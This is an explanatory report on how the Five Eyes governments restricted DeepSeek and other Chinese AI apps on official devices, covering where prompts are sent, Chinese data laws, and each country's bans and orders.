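# Restrictions on DeepSeek and other Chinese AI applications by the Five Eyes governments

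## What is DeepSeek, and where does what a user types into it go?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Its chatbot, also called DeepSeek, is a rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT and became one of the most downloaded apps in the world in January 2025. Within weeks, governments began telling their staff to keep it off work phones and computers. Several of those governments belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They usually impose a government-device ban, which prohibits installing or using a product on official equipment and networks but leaves the public free to use it.

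The Five Eyes grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States to share intercepted communications. The other three countries joined over the next decade. Members share intelligence, but each government decides for itself what its officials may install on their work phones, and the five have made different decisions about DeepSeek.

### The company and its models

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that paid for most of DeepSeek's early work. DeepSeek first took outside money in 2026. The round closed in June and raised 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), according to 黄 (2026), in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Huxiu. The investors included the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and China's national AI industry fund, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek或冲刺IPO 估值超4800亿元 梁文锋成AI圈新首富*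 (2026).

DeepSeek's investors include a state fund, but it can have hardly any votes. In August 2026 Liang owned 31.0% of the company directly and controlled another 68.7% through two partnerships, according to a DeepSeek statement quoted in 金融界's *宇树科技IPO定价出炉，梁文锋旗下DeepSeek获战略配售* (2026). That leaves less than 0.3% under anyone else's control. Most outside investors hold their stakes through one of Liang's partnerships, with no vote and a five-year bar on selling, 黄 writes. Any power the Chinese authorities have over the company therefore comes from something other than its shares.

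DeepSeek drew governments' attention with R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 came close to the best American models, apparently at a fraction of their cost. This alarmed investors, whose selling cut the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia by roughly $600 billion, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*.

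R1 is now well out of date. DeepSeek released previews of two successors, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, on 24 April 2026 and updated both over the summer. On 10 September it added V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model with 552 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model), of which only 8 billion are active at a time (Doets, 2026, *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*). All of these models have open weights, which means anyone can download their parameters and run them on their own computers. "Using DeepSeek" can therefore mean running a model locally rather than using the company's own service.

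### Following one prompt

If an official asks a DeepSeek model to summarise a draft briefing note, who can read the note depends on whose computer runs the model.

If the official uses DeepSeek's hosted service, meaning the company's own app, website or programming interface, the note travels to servers in China without passing through a foreign subsidiary. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis explains in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that the Chinese company collects the data directly and is solely responsible for it from that moment. DeepSeek can read the note there. The affiliates and contractors that handle DeepSeek's storage, analytics and model training can potentially read it too, as can the Chinese authorities if DeepSeek complies with a demand from them.

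In April 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data, including their prompts, to several companies in China and the United States without proper consent. MLex (2025) reported that one of these companies was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance. DeepSeek has since blocked the transfers to Volcano Engine, according to Christakis.

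A software company anywhere can use DeepSeek's programming interface to build a product that forwards its customers' prompts to DeepSeek's servers, and an official using that product may see no sign of DeepSeek. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover such users and leaves it to the developer to tell them what happens to their data.

Because the weights are open, Western cloud and software companies can also run the model. Microsoft and Amazon both put R1 on their cloud platforms within days of the January 2025 panic. What a user types then goes to the host's data centre, and DeepSeek never receives it. The host may be able to read it, within the limits of its contract and security design, and courts with jurisdiction over the host may be able to demand it. If a British or Australian agency uses an American cloud, those include American courts, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities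 require US providers to produce data they hold abroad.

Using DeepSeek through a Western service does not guarantee that prompts stay on Western servers, though. When DeepSeek updated V4-Pro in August 2026, the new version appeared on OpenRouter, an American service that passes prompts on to whichever company runs a given model. DeepSeek published the weights only afterwards, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded at the time (Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*). Until then, presumably only DeepSeek could run the new version, so OpenRouter would have sent prompts for it to DeepSeek.

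If an agency downloads the weights and runs the model on its own computers, only its own staff and administrators can access the note. Christakis considers this a real protection against Chinese disclosure laws and lapses in DeepSeek's security, though it does not protect against flaws in the model itself. The practical obstacle is size. *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) reports that V4-Pro was an 865-gigabyte download at its April release. Running it takes specialised hardware that most offices do not own. V4-Flash, at 160 gigabytes, can run on a single well-equipped server.

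### What the hosted service collects

DeepSeek (2026) tells users in its privacy policy, dated 10 February 2026, that it collects, processes and stores their personal data in China. This data includes account details, everything the user types, device and network information, logs, location and cookies. DeepSeek keeps account details and prompts for as long as the account exists, and uses prompts to train its models. It may also share data with law enforcement and public authorities where it believes in good faith that it needs to.

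Most online services collect much the same data, according to interest.co.nz's *Chinese AI DeepSeek is copping bans from official use around the world*. But the version of the privacy policy in force in early 2025 included one alarming item, "keystroke patterns or rhythms". The way a person types can identify them and might even help someone infer a password, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy*. DeepSeek deleted the item on 14 February 2025. *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* reports the company's later explanation that it had never collected such data in any country and had written the clause too early, while still designing the service. We have only the company's word for this, but the old clause alone does not show that DeepSeek logged keystrokes.

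DeepSeek still stores user data in China. Christakis writes that DeepSeek's December 2024 policy did not give the servers' location, but in January 2025 BGR was already quoting a passage that placed them in China.

DeepSeek has expanded its policy's clauses on training. In the 14 February 2025 version, the table for users in Britain and the rest of Europe listed prompts, messages to the company, device data and logs as material for improving and training its technology (DeepSeek, 2025). The 2026 table adds account details, location and cookies. The newer policy also lists "foundation model training" among the tasks that affiliated companies perform with user data. Christakis notes that European users can opt out of training, but regulators have yet to show how they would check that DeepSeek honours the choice.

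### What Chinese law can require

The location of the servers matters because the Chinese authorities can require companies there to help with intelligence work. Western officials most often cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies require that help. Anyone who obstructs the agencies' lawful work risks up to 15 days' detention under Article 28, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

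Two other laws are more specific about data. Article 35 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security bodies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. Article 30 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), as amended from January 2026, requires network operators to give the same bodies technical support.

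Lawyers and analysts disagree about how far all this reaches. The broad reading dates from the weeks after the intelligence law passed. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, pointed out that the law does not define "intelligence" and ties it to a concept of national security broad enough to cover almost anything, from military affairs to culture. Tanner also found no explicit right to refuse a request and no procedure for suspending an improper one.

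The narrower reading relies on qualifications in the text. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and lawful interests. Article 11 directs the agencies towards information about foreign-linked acts that endanger China's security, which covers much less than all the data on a company's servers. Jeremy Daum of the translation project China Law Translate doubts that Article 7 was meant to make companies actively help gather information. The data law also requires officials to complete "strict approval formalities" before they obtain data. When that clause was still a draft, DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China’s Draft Data Security Law* treated it as a possible step towards limiting the intelligence law.

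The telecoms company Huawei relied on the narrow reading in 2018, when it gave US regulators a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. The firm argued that no Chinese law could force Huawei to build secret access into its equipment and that the intelligence law did not apply to its foreign subsidiaries. For *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, Yang (2019) asked other lawyers about the opinion. Lester Ross, a partner at WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument about secret access "disingenuous" because it sidestepped the general duty to cooperate. Paul Haswell of Pinsent Masons in Hong Kong thought the argument about foreign subsidiaries was irrelevant, since a company that refused the state would suffer for it regardless of the law. Several lawyers told Yang that Huawei would find it especially hard to refuse a request for data stored in China.

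DeepSeek's hosted service falls into that last category. The dispute over foreign subsidiaries, which was important in Huawei's case, hardly applies to a Chinese company that stores its users' prompts on servers in China. It remains unclear whether the agencies could lawfully obtain a given prompt, and whether anything would stop them from obtaining it unlawfully.

Beijing denies that it makes such requests. Li Keqiang, then premier, told reporters in 2019 that asking Chinese companies to spy on other countries was "not consistent with Chinese law", as quoted in South China Morning Post's *US concerns about China’s data security should be addressed*. Chinese officials have also presented a 2020 data security initiative as a promise not to ask their companies for data held overseas, according to Pekingnology's *China has promised not to ask Chinese tech companies for overseas data*. Even if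 China keeps that promise, it may not protect an official in Ottawa whose prompt is already on a server in China.

Chinese companies sometimes resist demands for data at home. The ride-hailing firm Didi at first withheld data from police investigating the murders of passengers, and Tencent and Alibaba declined to give transaction records to a credit-reporting programme under the central bank. Neither case involved an intelligence agency. Cory (2026) argues in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the exact limits of Article 7 matter less than the lack of an independent court that could block a demand for data and of a transparency rule that would reveal one. Cory also concedes that public evidence cannot settle whether Beijing sets out to gather foreign data. The laws make access to prompts possible, and probably hard for DeepSeek to refuse, but they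 are not evidence that anyone has asked for it.

### The bans that came before

Governments had restricted foreign software over similar concerns before. In September 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to find and remove antivirus products from Kaspersky, a Russian company, citing laws that could compel it to help Russian intelligence services.

TikTok followed, and this time all five countries acted within about four months. Congress passed a law against the app on federal devices in December 2022, and in February 2023 the White House gave agencies 30 days to remove it. Canada blocked TikTok on government devices on 28 February, and the British government did the same on 16 March. New Zealand took a narrower step on 17 March, when its parliamentary administration announced a block on devices with access to parliament's network. Australia acted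 on 4 April through a mandatory direction to government entities under its Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the same instrument it later used against DeepSeek.

Canada went further on 30 October 2023, when it removed Kaspersky's products and the Chinese messaging app WeChat from government mobile devices. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Minister Anand announces a ban on the use of WeChat and Kaspersky* (2023), the country's chief information officer judged the risk to privacy and security unacceptable because the apps' methods of collecting data gave them considerable access to a phone's contents. The government imposed the ban even though it had "no evidence that government information has been compromised", and it left members of the public to decide for themselves whether to use the apps.

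## What did Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom decide?

Of the four governments, only Australia's ordered all its departments to remove DeepSeek. Canada's chief information officer recommended that departments restrict it. New Zealand's parliament barred it from the parliamentary network, and Britain relied on a general rule that officials may use only AI tools their department has approved. All four took these positions in February and March 2025, though individual British departments have since gone further.

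### Australia

Stephanie Foster, the civil servant who heads Australia's Department of Home Affairs, issued PSPF Direction 001-2025 on the evening of 4 February 2025. It took effect at 10.30 that night, according to SBS's *Chinese AI app DeepSeek banned on all Australian government devices*. On the advice of the national security and intelligence agencies, Foster had concluded that DeepSeek posed "an unacceptable level of security risk" to the government. Her reasons, quoted in InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, were DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the risk that a foreign government could use "extrajudicial directions", contrary to Australian law, to obtain that data. Foster does not name China in this passage, but she is presumably referring to laws such as China's 2017 intelligence law.

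Each government entity had to find and remove every copy of DeepSeek's products on its systems and devices, block staff from installing the app or opening the website, and report back when it had finished (Truu and Hegarty, 2025, *Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*). The state of Queensland adopted the same rule, and its *Restricted applications, products and web services policy* (Queensland Government, 2025) describes how agencies can carry it out. The software an agency already uses to manage its phones and laptops can identify the app, delete it and stop anyone reinstalling it, while internet filters can block the website.

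An agency can ask for an exemption only if it needs DeepSeek for national security or regulatory work, including law enforcement. Exemptions last for a limited time, according to Startup Daily's *Chinese gen AI app DeepSeek has been banned from Australian government devices* (2025). These terms are stricter than the 2023 TikTok rule, which let an agency's own chief security officer approve an exemption for any "legitimate business reason".

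Foster's power comes from the PSPF, which lets the Home Affairs secretary issue directions after considering advice from the government's technical authorities. The head of each entity must then comply, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. The framework is government policy, according to the law firm Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025). It is binding because of a directive that the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, issued on 1 November 2024. The directive, reproduced in the department's *Security of government business*, instructs the heads of "non-corporate Commonwealth entities" to follow the framework.

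Burke's and Foster's directives require only non-corporate entities to remove DeepSeek. A non-corporate entity, such as a government department, is legally part of the Australian state. A corporate entity is a separate legal person, usually with its own board. The broadcasters ABC and SBS and the postal service, Australia Post, are corporate entities, so neither directive covers them. They are excluded because of their legal form, which doesn't mean DeepSeek would be less risky for them to use.

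Australia had 104 non-corporate and 74 corporate entities in May 2026, according to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan*. HR Career's *DeepSeek sees government bans* reports that the direction binds bodies including the Australian Electoral Commission and the Bureau of Meteorology. Politicians and their staff must also comply. Anyone may still use DeepSeek on a personal device, though the government's cyber security envoy, Andrew Charlton, advised the public to be "vigilant" and not to upload anything they would not want made public.

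Burke described the government's approach as "country-agnostic" and focused on the risk to its own systems. This fairly describes the procedure. For instance, a July 2024 direction requires entities to check the technology they buy for signs of foreign ownership, control or influence, whatever the country. According to Startup Daily, Foster later told a Senate hearing that the DeepSeek ban and a Kaspersky ban issued 17 days later both built on this series of directions. But the published directions bar only DeepSeek's and Kaspersky's products outright by name, and the 2023 direction restricted TikTok, which was also Chinese-owned. The word "extrajudicial" in Foster's reasons may partly explain this, because American authorities can also demand data from US companies but usually go through a court.

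#### The states and territories

New South Wales acted before the Australian federal government. On 30 January 2025, its Department of Customer Service told staff it had blocked DeepSeek on work devices and systems after analysing "the way the platform handles data and accesses technical information", the trade magazine Information Age reported. The department told iTnews, for the article *Most Australian states and territories ban DeepSeek*, that it treated many new applications this way, so the block may have begun as routine caution.

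The other states and territories followed the federal government. South Australia issued its ruling on 5 February, and the Australian Capital Territory's ban took effect on 10 February. Tasmania was undecided until 11 February, when its premier issued a direction, which Morgan-Wicks announced to state employees the same day in *Banning DeepSeek* (2025). Queensland, Western Australia and the Northern Territory also introduced bans, and Victoria announced that it was drafting one. Western Australia gave its agencies until 19 February to report that they had complied (WA Government, *Restrictions on the use of DeepSeek Products, Applications and Web Services*, 2025).

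Some Australian states added more detailed rules. The SA Government's *SACSF Ruling 4 Use of DeepSeek in the South Australian Government* requires agencies to tell staff not to use DeepSeek for any government work or enter government information into it. This covers an official who pastes a work document into the app on a private phone, which a rule limited to government devices would not. Agencies that let staff read official email on their own phones must also assess the risk of having DeepSeek installed on those phones.

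Victoria allows more exceptions. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* lets the head of a public body approve DeepSeek for law enforcement or regulatory work. Staff must then use a separate device with no access to official information, sign in with a generic or specially approved email address, and enter only material that is already public. A body that wants to depart from the guideline altogether must explain why in writing to the head of the premier's department.

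South Australia and Victoria bar everything that DeepSeek or its affiliates supply "directly or indirectly", which could cover a third-party product that passes prompts to DeepSeek's servers. Both states exempt open-source language models if the "entire codebase" is open to inspection, the agency runs the model locally on a government system, and it has taken suitable precautions. The two states use identical wording, which suggests a common source, quite possibly the federal direction. Home Affairs' public summary of that direction mentions no such exemption.

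DeepSeek's own models may not qualify for the exemption. Someone who has a model's weights can run it without being able to inspect everything that went into making it. If "entire codebase" is read strictly, the exemption could apply to very little.

### Canada

Canada's decision came two days after Australia's and was much weaker. On 6 February 2025 Dominic Rochon, the federal government's chief information officer, sent departments a memo recommending that they restrict the DeepSeek chatbot on government devices. Shared Services Canada, which provides technology to much of the federal government, had already restricted it on the phones it manages. According to the Canadian Press, Rochon called the step precautionary and cited "serious privacy concerns" about the "inappropriate collection and retention of sensitive personal information".

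Global News' *DeepSeek banned on some Canadian government devices over privacy fears* reports that, in the message, Rochon also encouraged the agency's client departments to work with it to extend the restriction to devices they managed themselves. He wrote that organisations outside the agency's services "should consider blocking" both the app and the website. DeepSeek was therefore restricted on phones managed by Shared Services Canada, but on other devices the restriction depended on whether the department took the advice.

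The Treasury Board Secretariat, where Rochon worked, had gone further in 2023, when it banned TikTok, WeChat and Kaspersky. The government evidently could have banned DeepSeek too, and Rochon did not explain in his message why a recommendation was enough this time. Brett Caraway, a media economist at the University of Toronto, thought the move was prudent but called it "a sort of half measure".

The Canadian reason also differs from the Australian one. Foster was concerned about what a foreign government could demand from DeepSeek. In the passages of Rochon's message that reached the press, Rochon objected to the data the company collects and keeps, and did not mention a foreign government. That objection would apply even if no Chinese agency ever asked for the data.

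The province of British Columbia acted a day earlier than Ottawa and more firmly. On 5 February its chief information officer, Hayden Lansdell, told civil servants that DeepSeek represented "an unacceptable risk to government's systems". From the next day, his office would block all web access to it, ask anyone who had installed the app on a government-managed phone to remove it, and watch for new installations. MacLeod (2025) pointed out in *BC, Canada Ban Public Sector Staff from Using Chinese-Owned DeepSeek AI* that Lansdell did not specify the risk. He said only that his office could not "confidently ensure" the level of security that using DeepSeek would require.

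### New Zealand

New Zealand's ban applies to its parliament. In early February 2025 the Parliamentary Service, which runs parliament's network and devices, advised MPs to "strongly refrain" from using DeepSeek while it reviewed the app. On 20 February it told them that the Speaker, Gerry Brownlee, had decided to block DeepSeek, with the endorsement of the cross-party commission that oversees the service. The NZ Herald published the message in full.

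The service blocked DeepSeek's app and website first, at the end of that day. On 24 February it also blocked WeChat, RedNote and CapCut. Of the four, only DeepSeek is an AI chatbot. WeChat is a messaging and payments app, RedNote is a social network, and CapCut is a video editor from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. All four are Chinese, and RNZ's *MPs instructed to remove four Chinese apps from parliamentary devices* (2025) confirmed that the service did not block ChatGPT.

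To enforce the rule, the service deletes the apps from phones it has issued and prevents anyone from downloading them again. An MP who connects a personal phone to the parliamentary network must uninstall them, or the phone shows up as "non-compliant" and cannot open Parliament's own applications. MPs can still use all four apps on a device that never connects to the network. Two MPs of the governing National party, Carlos Cheung and Nancy Lu, told RNZ they already kept such apps on personal devices. Lu uses WeChat and RedNote to reach Chinese New Zealanders.

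Rafael Gonzalez-Montero, the service's chief executive, cited similar decisions abroad, discussions with partners in New Zealand and overseas, and the service's own cybersecurity analysis. On that basis, the commission found the risks "not acceptable in the current New Zealand parliamentary environment". The statement does not identify the risks or distinguish a chatbot's risks from a video editor's. Gonzalez-Montero did not say whether the ban was permanent, but he said the service reviewed all applications regularly.

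The decision does not bind ministries. Alastair MacGibbon of the Australian security firm CyberCX had urged both countries to require critical infrastructure operators to restrict DeepSeek on company devices. When the decision was announced, a spokeswoman for Shane Reti, the minister for science, innovation and technology, told the Herald that he was "not considering options to regulate such apps". Judith Collins, the minister responsible for New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, declined to comment.

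### United Kingdom

Britain has no government-wide ban that names DeepSeek. In February 2025 an MP asked the Cabinet Office for its view of Australia's decision. The minister Abena Oppong-Asare (2025), in *Government Departments*, replied on 3 March that existing rules covered new AI tools. Under the AI Playbook, the government's guidance for departments, officials should use only "corporately assured" generative AI tools to process government information. A separate policy on mobile devices requires security and technology teams to approve any app before an official downloads it. Oppong-Asare had cited the same rule on AI tools in an answer about DeepSeek on 11 February.

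"Corporately assured" means, in effect, that a department has checked a tool against its security standards and approved it. Foster's Australian direction bars one company's products and leaves other AI tools to other policies, whereas the British rule excludes every tool until a department approves it. The British rule also lets ministers avoid commenting on DeepSeek in particular. When asked that March whether the Ministry of Defence had banned DeepSeek, the defence minister Maria Eagle (2025), in *Ministry of Defence*, would not comment on specifics and cited the general rule.

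The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to more than 20 million people, was apparently the first department to bar DeepSeek by name. In 2024 it had stopped staff from using any public AI application at work. Trendall (2025) reported in *DWP reverses ban on ChatGPT and other generative AI tools* that the department began allowing AI tools for official business in May 2025, with one exception: "Users must not attempt to access DeepSeek AI on DWP devices." A spokesperson said that the department was "restricting some capabilities to ensure safe use" but gave no reason specific to DeepSeek. The sentence is still in DWP's *Acceptable Use policy*, updated on 14 January 2026. The policy applies to employees and to contractors, consultants and suppliers with access to the department's systems, and a serious breach can lead to dismissal.

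In June 2026, UK members of parliament asked departments whether ministers, advisers and officials could use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok for official work. Sarah Jones (2026), in *Home Office*, stated the general rule that officials may not use public or consumer versions of these tools for official business unless their department has specifically assured and approved them.

Most of the British departments that answered treat DeepSeek much like its American rivals. Rachel Blake (2026), in *Treasury*, ruled out the public versions of all five tools and described HMT-GPT, an internal tool the Treasury built on Claude and ChatGPT. Olivia Bailey (2026), in *Department for Education*, listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek as tools that staff may not use with departmental information. Kate Dearden (2026), in *Department for Business and Trade*, wrote that the department does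 not "routinely" permit any of them but will consider proposals. Seema Malhotra (2026), in *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, said the Foreign Office has cleared only Microsoft Copilot.

The environment department, Defra, lets staff open Gemini, Claude and Grok to experiment with them, under strict guidance against entering personal, sensitive or restricted data. But access to DeepSeek is "explicitly prohibited and prevented by network rules", Angela Eagle (2026) wrote in *Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*. At least two British departments therefore have their own DeepSeek bans, and there may be more, since a department can block a website without announcing it.

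UK ministers have left the public to decide whether to use Chinese AI. In December 2025, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan was asked about the spread of open-source Chinese models. He said they could benefit innovation and competition, but that malicious users could remove their safeguards (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). He advised consumers and businesses to consider "whether they trust the organisation hosting the model". This advice is more apt than a general warning about Chinese models would be, because the host receives the prompts.

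### Other Chinese models

Officials might also want to try other Chinese AI models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi, which, like DeepSeek, have open weights and hosted services. None of the restrictions that the four countries announced on DeepSeek names either model. Western Australia's direction expressly excludes other AI products, and Queensland's published list of restricted software contains only TikTok, DeepSeek and Kaspersky.

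Australia has since created a less public way to bar other products. On 22 October 2025 Foster issued Direction 004-2025, which requires entities to follow a new Commonwealth Technology Standard. The standard includes a Deny List, and entities had until 31 October to remove everything on it, according to Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025). They must also remove or block anything that Home Affairs adds later, so the department no longer needs a separate direction for each product. The department's public summary does not say what is on the list, so Qwen or Kimi could already be on it.

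Britain's approved-tools rule covers Qwen and Kimi without naming them. Treasury officials, for example, may not use the public app of either Kimi or DeepSeek for government work. So although Britain has no general DeepSeek ban, it may have the stricter rule on paper for Chinese products that no government has singled out. Enforcement is less certain. Defra's network blocks DeepSeek, but the department did not say in its answer whether it also blocks Qwen or Kimi.

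## How did the United States move from agency memos to a federal removal order?

The United States took about eighteen months to adopt a rule comparable to Australia's. From January 2025, federal agencies, states and Congress each restricted DeepSeek in their own part of government. On 24 July 2026, Secretary of Homeland Security Markwayne Mullin ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already had. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not publish the order until October.

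### The first agency bans

The Navy was among the first to act. On 24 January 2025 it emailed personnel telling them not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity", citing security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use. The Navy later said the email had only restated an existing rule on all public generative AI tools.

Some Pentagon staff used DeepSeek's chatbot on work computers for at least two days before the Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking the website on 28 January. Their prompts went to servers in China. Staff could still use R1 through Ask Sage, an approved platform that ran the model without connecting to Chinese servers.

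On 30 January the House of Representatives' administrative office told congressional staff that DeepSeek was under review and not authorised for official use, and warned that hackers were exploiting it to spread malicious software. The next day NASA barred DeepSeek from its data, devices and networks because the company's servers were outside the United States. In March the Commerce Department told its staff that DeepSeek was broadly prohibited on government equipment.

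Johnson (2026) points out in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that these agencies were using their own discretion. They could act quickly because an agency, like any employer, can block a website on its own network without new legal powers. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) described the pace as remarkable, although the worries resembled those behind an earlier procurement rule against Huawei and other Chinese equipment makers. But NASA's ban did not apply to staff at other agencies, and nothing obliged those agencies to adopt their own.

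### The states

Texas was the first state to announce a ban. On 31 January 2025 Governor Greg Abbott barred DeepSeek from state-issued devices, along with the social networks RedNote and Lemon8 and the share-trading apps Webull, Tiger Brokers and Moomoo. All six have Chinese links but only DeepSeek is an AI chatbot, so Abbott was evidently worried about Chinese access to data in general. New Zealand's parliament seems to have had a similar concern when it blocked a video editor along with DeepSeek.

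New York and Virginia named only DeepSeek in their bans. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced a ban on 10 February for devices and networks that the state's technology office manages. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, signed Executive Order 46 the following day. The order covers devices that the state owns or leases and networks that it owns or maintains, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*.

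Youngkin gave more reasons than most. He cited possible access by the Chinese government, as well as studies that had found unencrypted data transmission, a failure to block harmful prompts and a vulnerability to jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Only some of these reasons concern where the data goes, since a model that answers harmful prompts will presumably still do so when it runs on a server in Virginia.

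Other states soon named more Chinese AI products in bills and bans. By mid-February 2025, legislators in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills covering DeepSeek and other Chinese models, and the Kansas bill became law that April. In March, Alabama's governor, Kay Ivey, barred DeepSeek and Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up had released earlier that month. Oklahoma banned only DeepSeek. Texas added more Chinese companies to its list in January 2026, including Alibaba, the developer of Qwen.

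At least six states have bans on DeepSeek: Alabama, Kansas, New York, Oklahoma, Texas and Virginia. Alabama, Kansas and Texas also restrict other Chinese AI developers or their products. The count is probably higher, since a state's technology office can block an app without a governor's order. *DeepSeek Remains Unrestricted by US Government Amid Growing AI Competition* (Miller, 2026) described state restrictions as still increasing in June 2026.

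### Congress

Darin LaHood, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in the House on 7 February 2025. A Senate version, S. 765, followed later that month. The Senate version gives the White House budget office 60 days to write standards requiring executive agencies to remove the app, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. Neither bill would have removed the app directly. Congress had used the same indirect method against TikTok in 2022.

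The Senate bill covers the DeepSeek application and any successor from High-Flyer, DeepSeek's early backer, or from a company High-Flyer owns. This made sense in early 2025, when Inside Global Tech and others reported that High-Flyer owned DeepSeek. By August 2026, however, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled nearly all of the company. If High-Flyer no longer owns DeepSeek, DeepSeek could release a new app under another name, and the bill would not cover it.

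In June 2025 a bipartisan group introduced a broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act. It would bar Chinese AI systems generally from federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, told a hearing the day it was introduced that the United States and China were in "a new Cold War". With a general ban, Congress would not have to legislate again for each new Chinese model.

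Congress passed a narrower restriction in December 2025. That year's Intelligence Authorization Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December as part of the annual defence act, restricts DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. This legal category includes classified networks and systems used for intelligence or military command.

AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, summarises a provision of this kind that prohibits "the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service" on those systems. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, must write standards for removing it, including from systems that contractors run. Agencies may still use DeepSeek for national security purposes and research if they take steps to reduce the risk.

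Section 1532 of the same act, a defence provision, requires the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from its systems and restricts contractors' use of it in defence work. Because the section covers AI that DeepSeek developed, it applies more clearly to downloaded weights than a ban on an "application" does. The Pentagon's 2025 block on DeepSeek's website had left the R1 model available through Ask Sage.

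After December 2025, federal law restricted DeepSeek in the military and on the intelligence agencies' most sensitive systems. Civilian departments such as the Treasury still had only their own rules.

### The order and the council behind it

Mullin closed most of that gap with Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. Such an order requires agencies to stop buying a product and remove copies they already have. Mullin's power to issue one comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which became law in December 2018, a little over a year after DHS ordered agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software.

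The 2018 act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council to judge whether a supplier or product endangers national security. A senior official from the White House budget office chairs it. According to a rule published on GovInfo, the other members come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Commerce, and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government.

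According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), agencies and outsiders can refer a product to the council, which reviews public and non-public information. If the council recommends action, the supplier has 30 days to respond. Homeland Security then decides whether to issue an order for civilian agencies, the Defense Department decides for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence decides for the intelligence agencies. A supplier can challenge an order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of being notified.

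The government had hardly used this procedure before. Its first public order, in September 2025, concerned Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. In DeepSeek's case, Mullin wrote that he acted after reviewing the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence". Because the council can use non-public information, his published reasons may be incomplete.

### What agencies must do

Agencies must immediately exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the exclusion covers approved-product lists and online marketplaces, so officials cannot buy even a small catalogue subscription that needs no formal contract. Agencies must also immediately remove any DeepSeek products from their systems or seek an exception.

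CISA (2025), the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, warned in general guidance on removal orders that an agency might have to pay to replace a product's functions and report its progress through a federal system called CyberScope. In the meantime, Mullin encouraged agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, add controls against data theft and flag unusual activity.

The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This clearly includes an American company's software that forwards prompts to DeepSeek's servers, and probably also a product that runs DeepSeek's weights in an American data centre.

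Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reads the phrase even more broadly, to cover any technology built with the help of DeepSeek's models. An agency would then have to remove an accounting program whose developers had used DeepSeek to write some of the code, even if the program itself contained no AI. The wording does not rule out this reading. Agencies would struggle to trace such products, a problem that Udinmwen (2026) also raises in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

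Woollacott adds that the ban applies to prime contractors and subcontractors serving federal agencies. People and businesses outside government may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

The order excludes national security systems and systems for compartmented intelligence, which only specially cleared staff may see, but the December 2025 act covers the intelligence agencies' national security systems and the Defense Department's systems. Both measures may leave out a civilian department's classified system if it is outside the intelligence agencies. Such a system is unlikely to have DeepSeek's app, because classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet.

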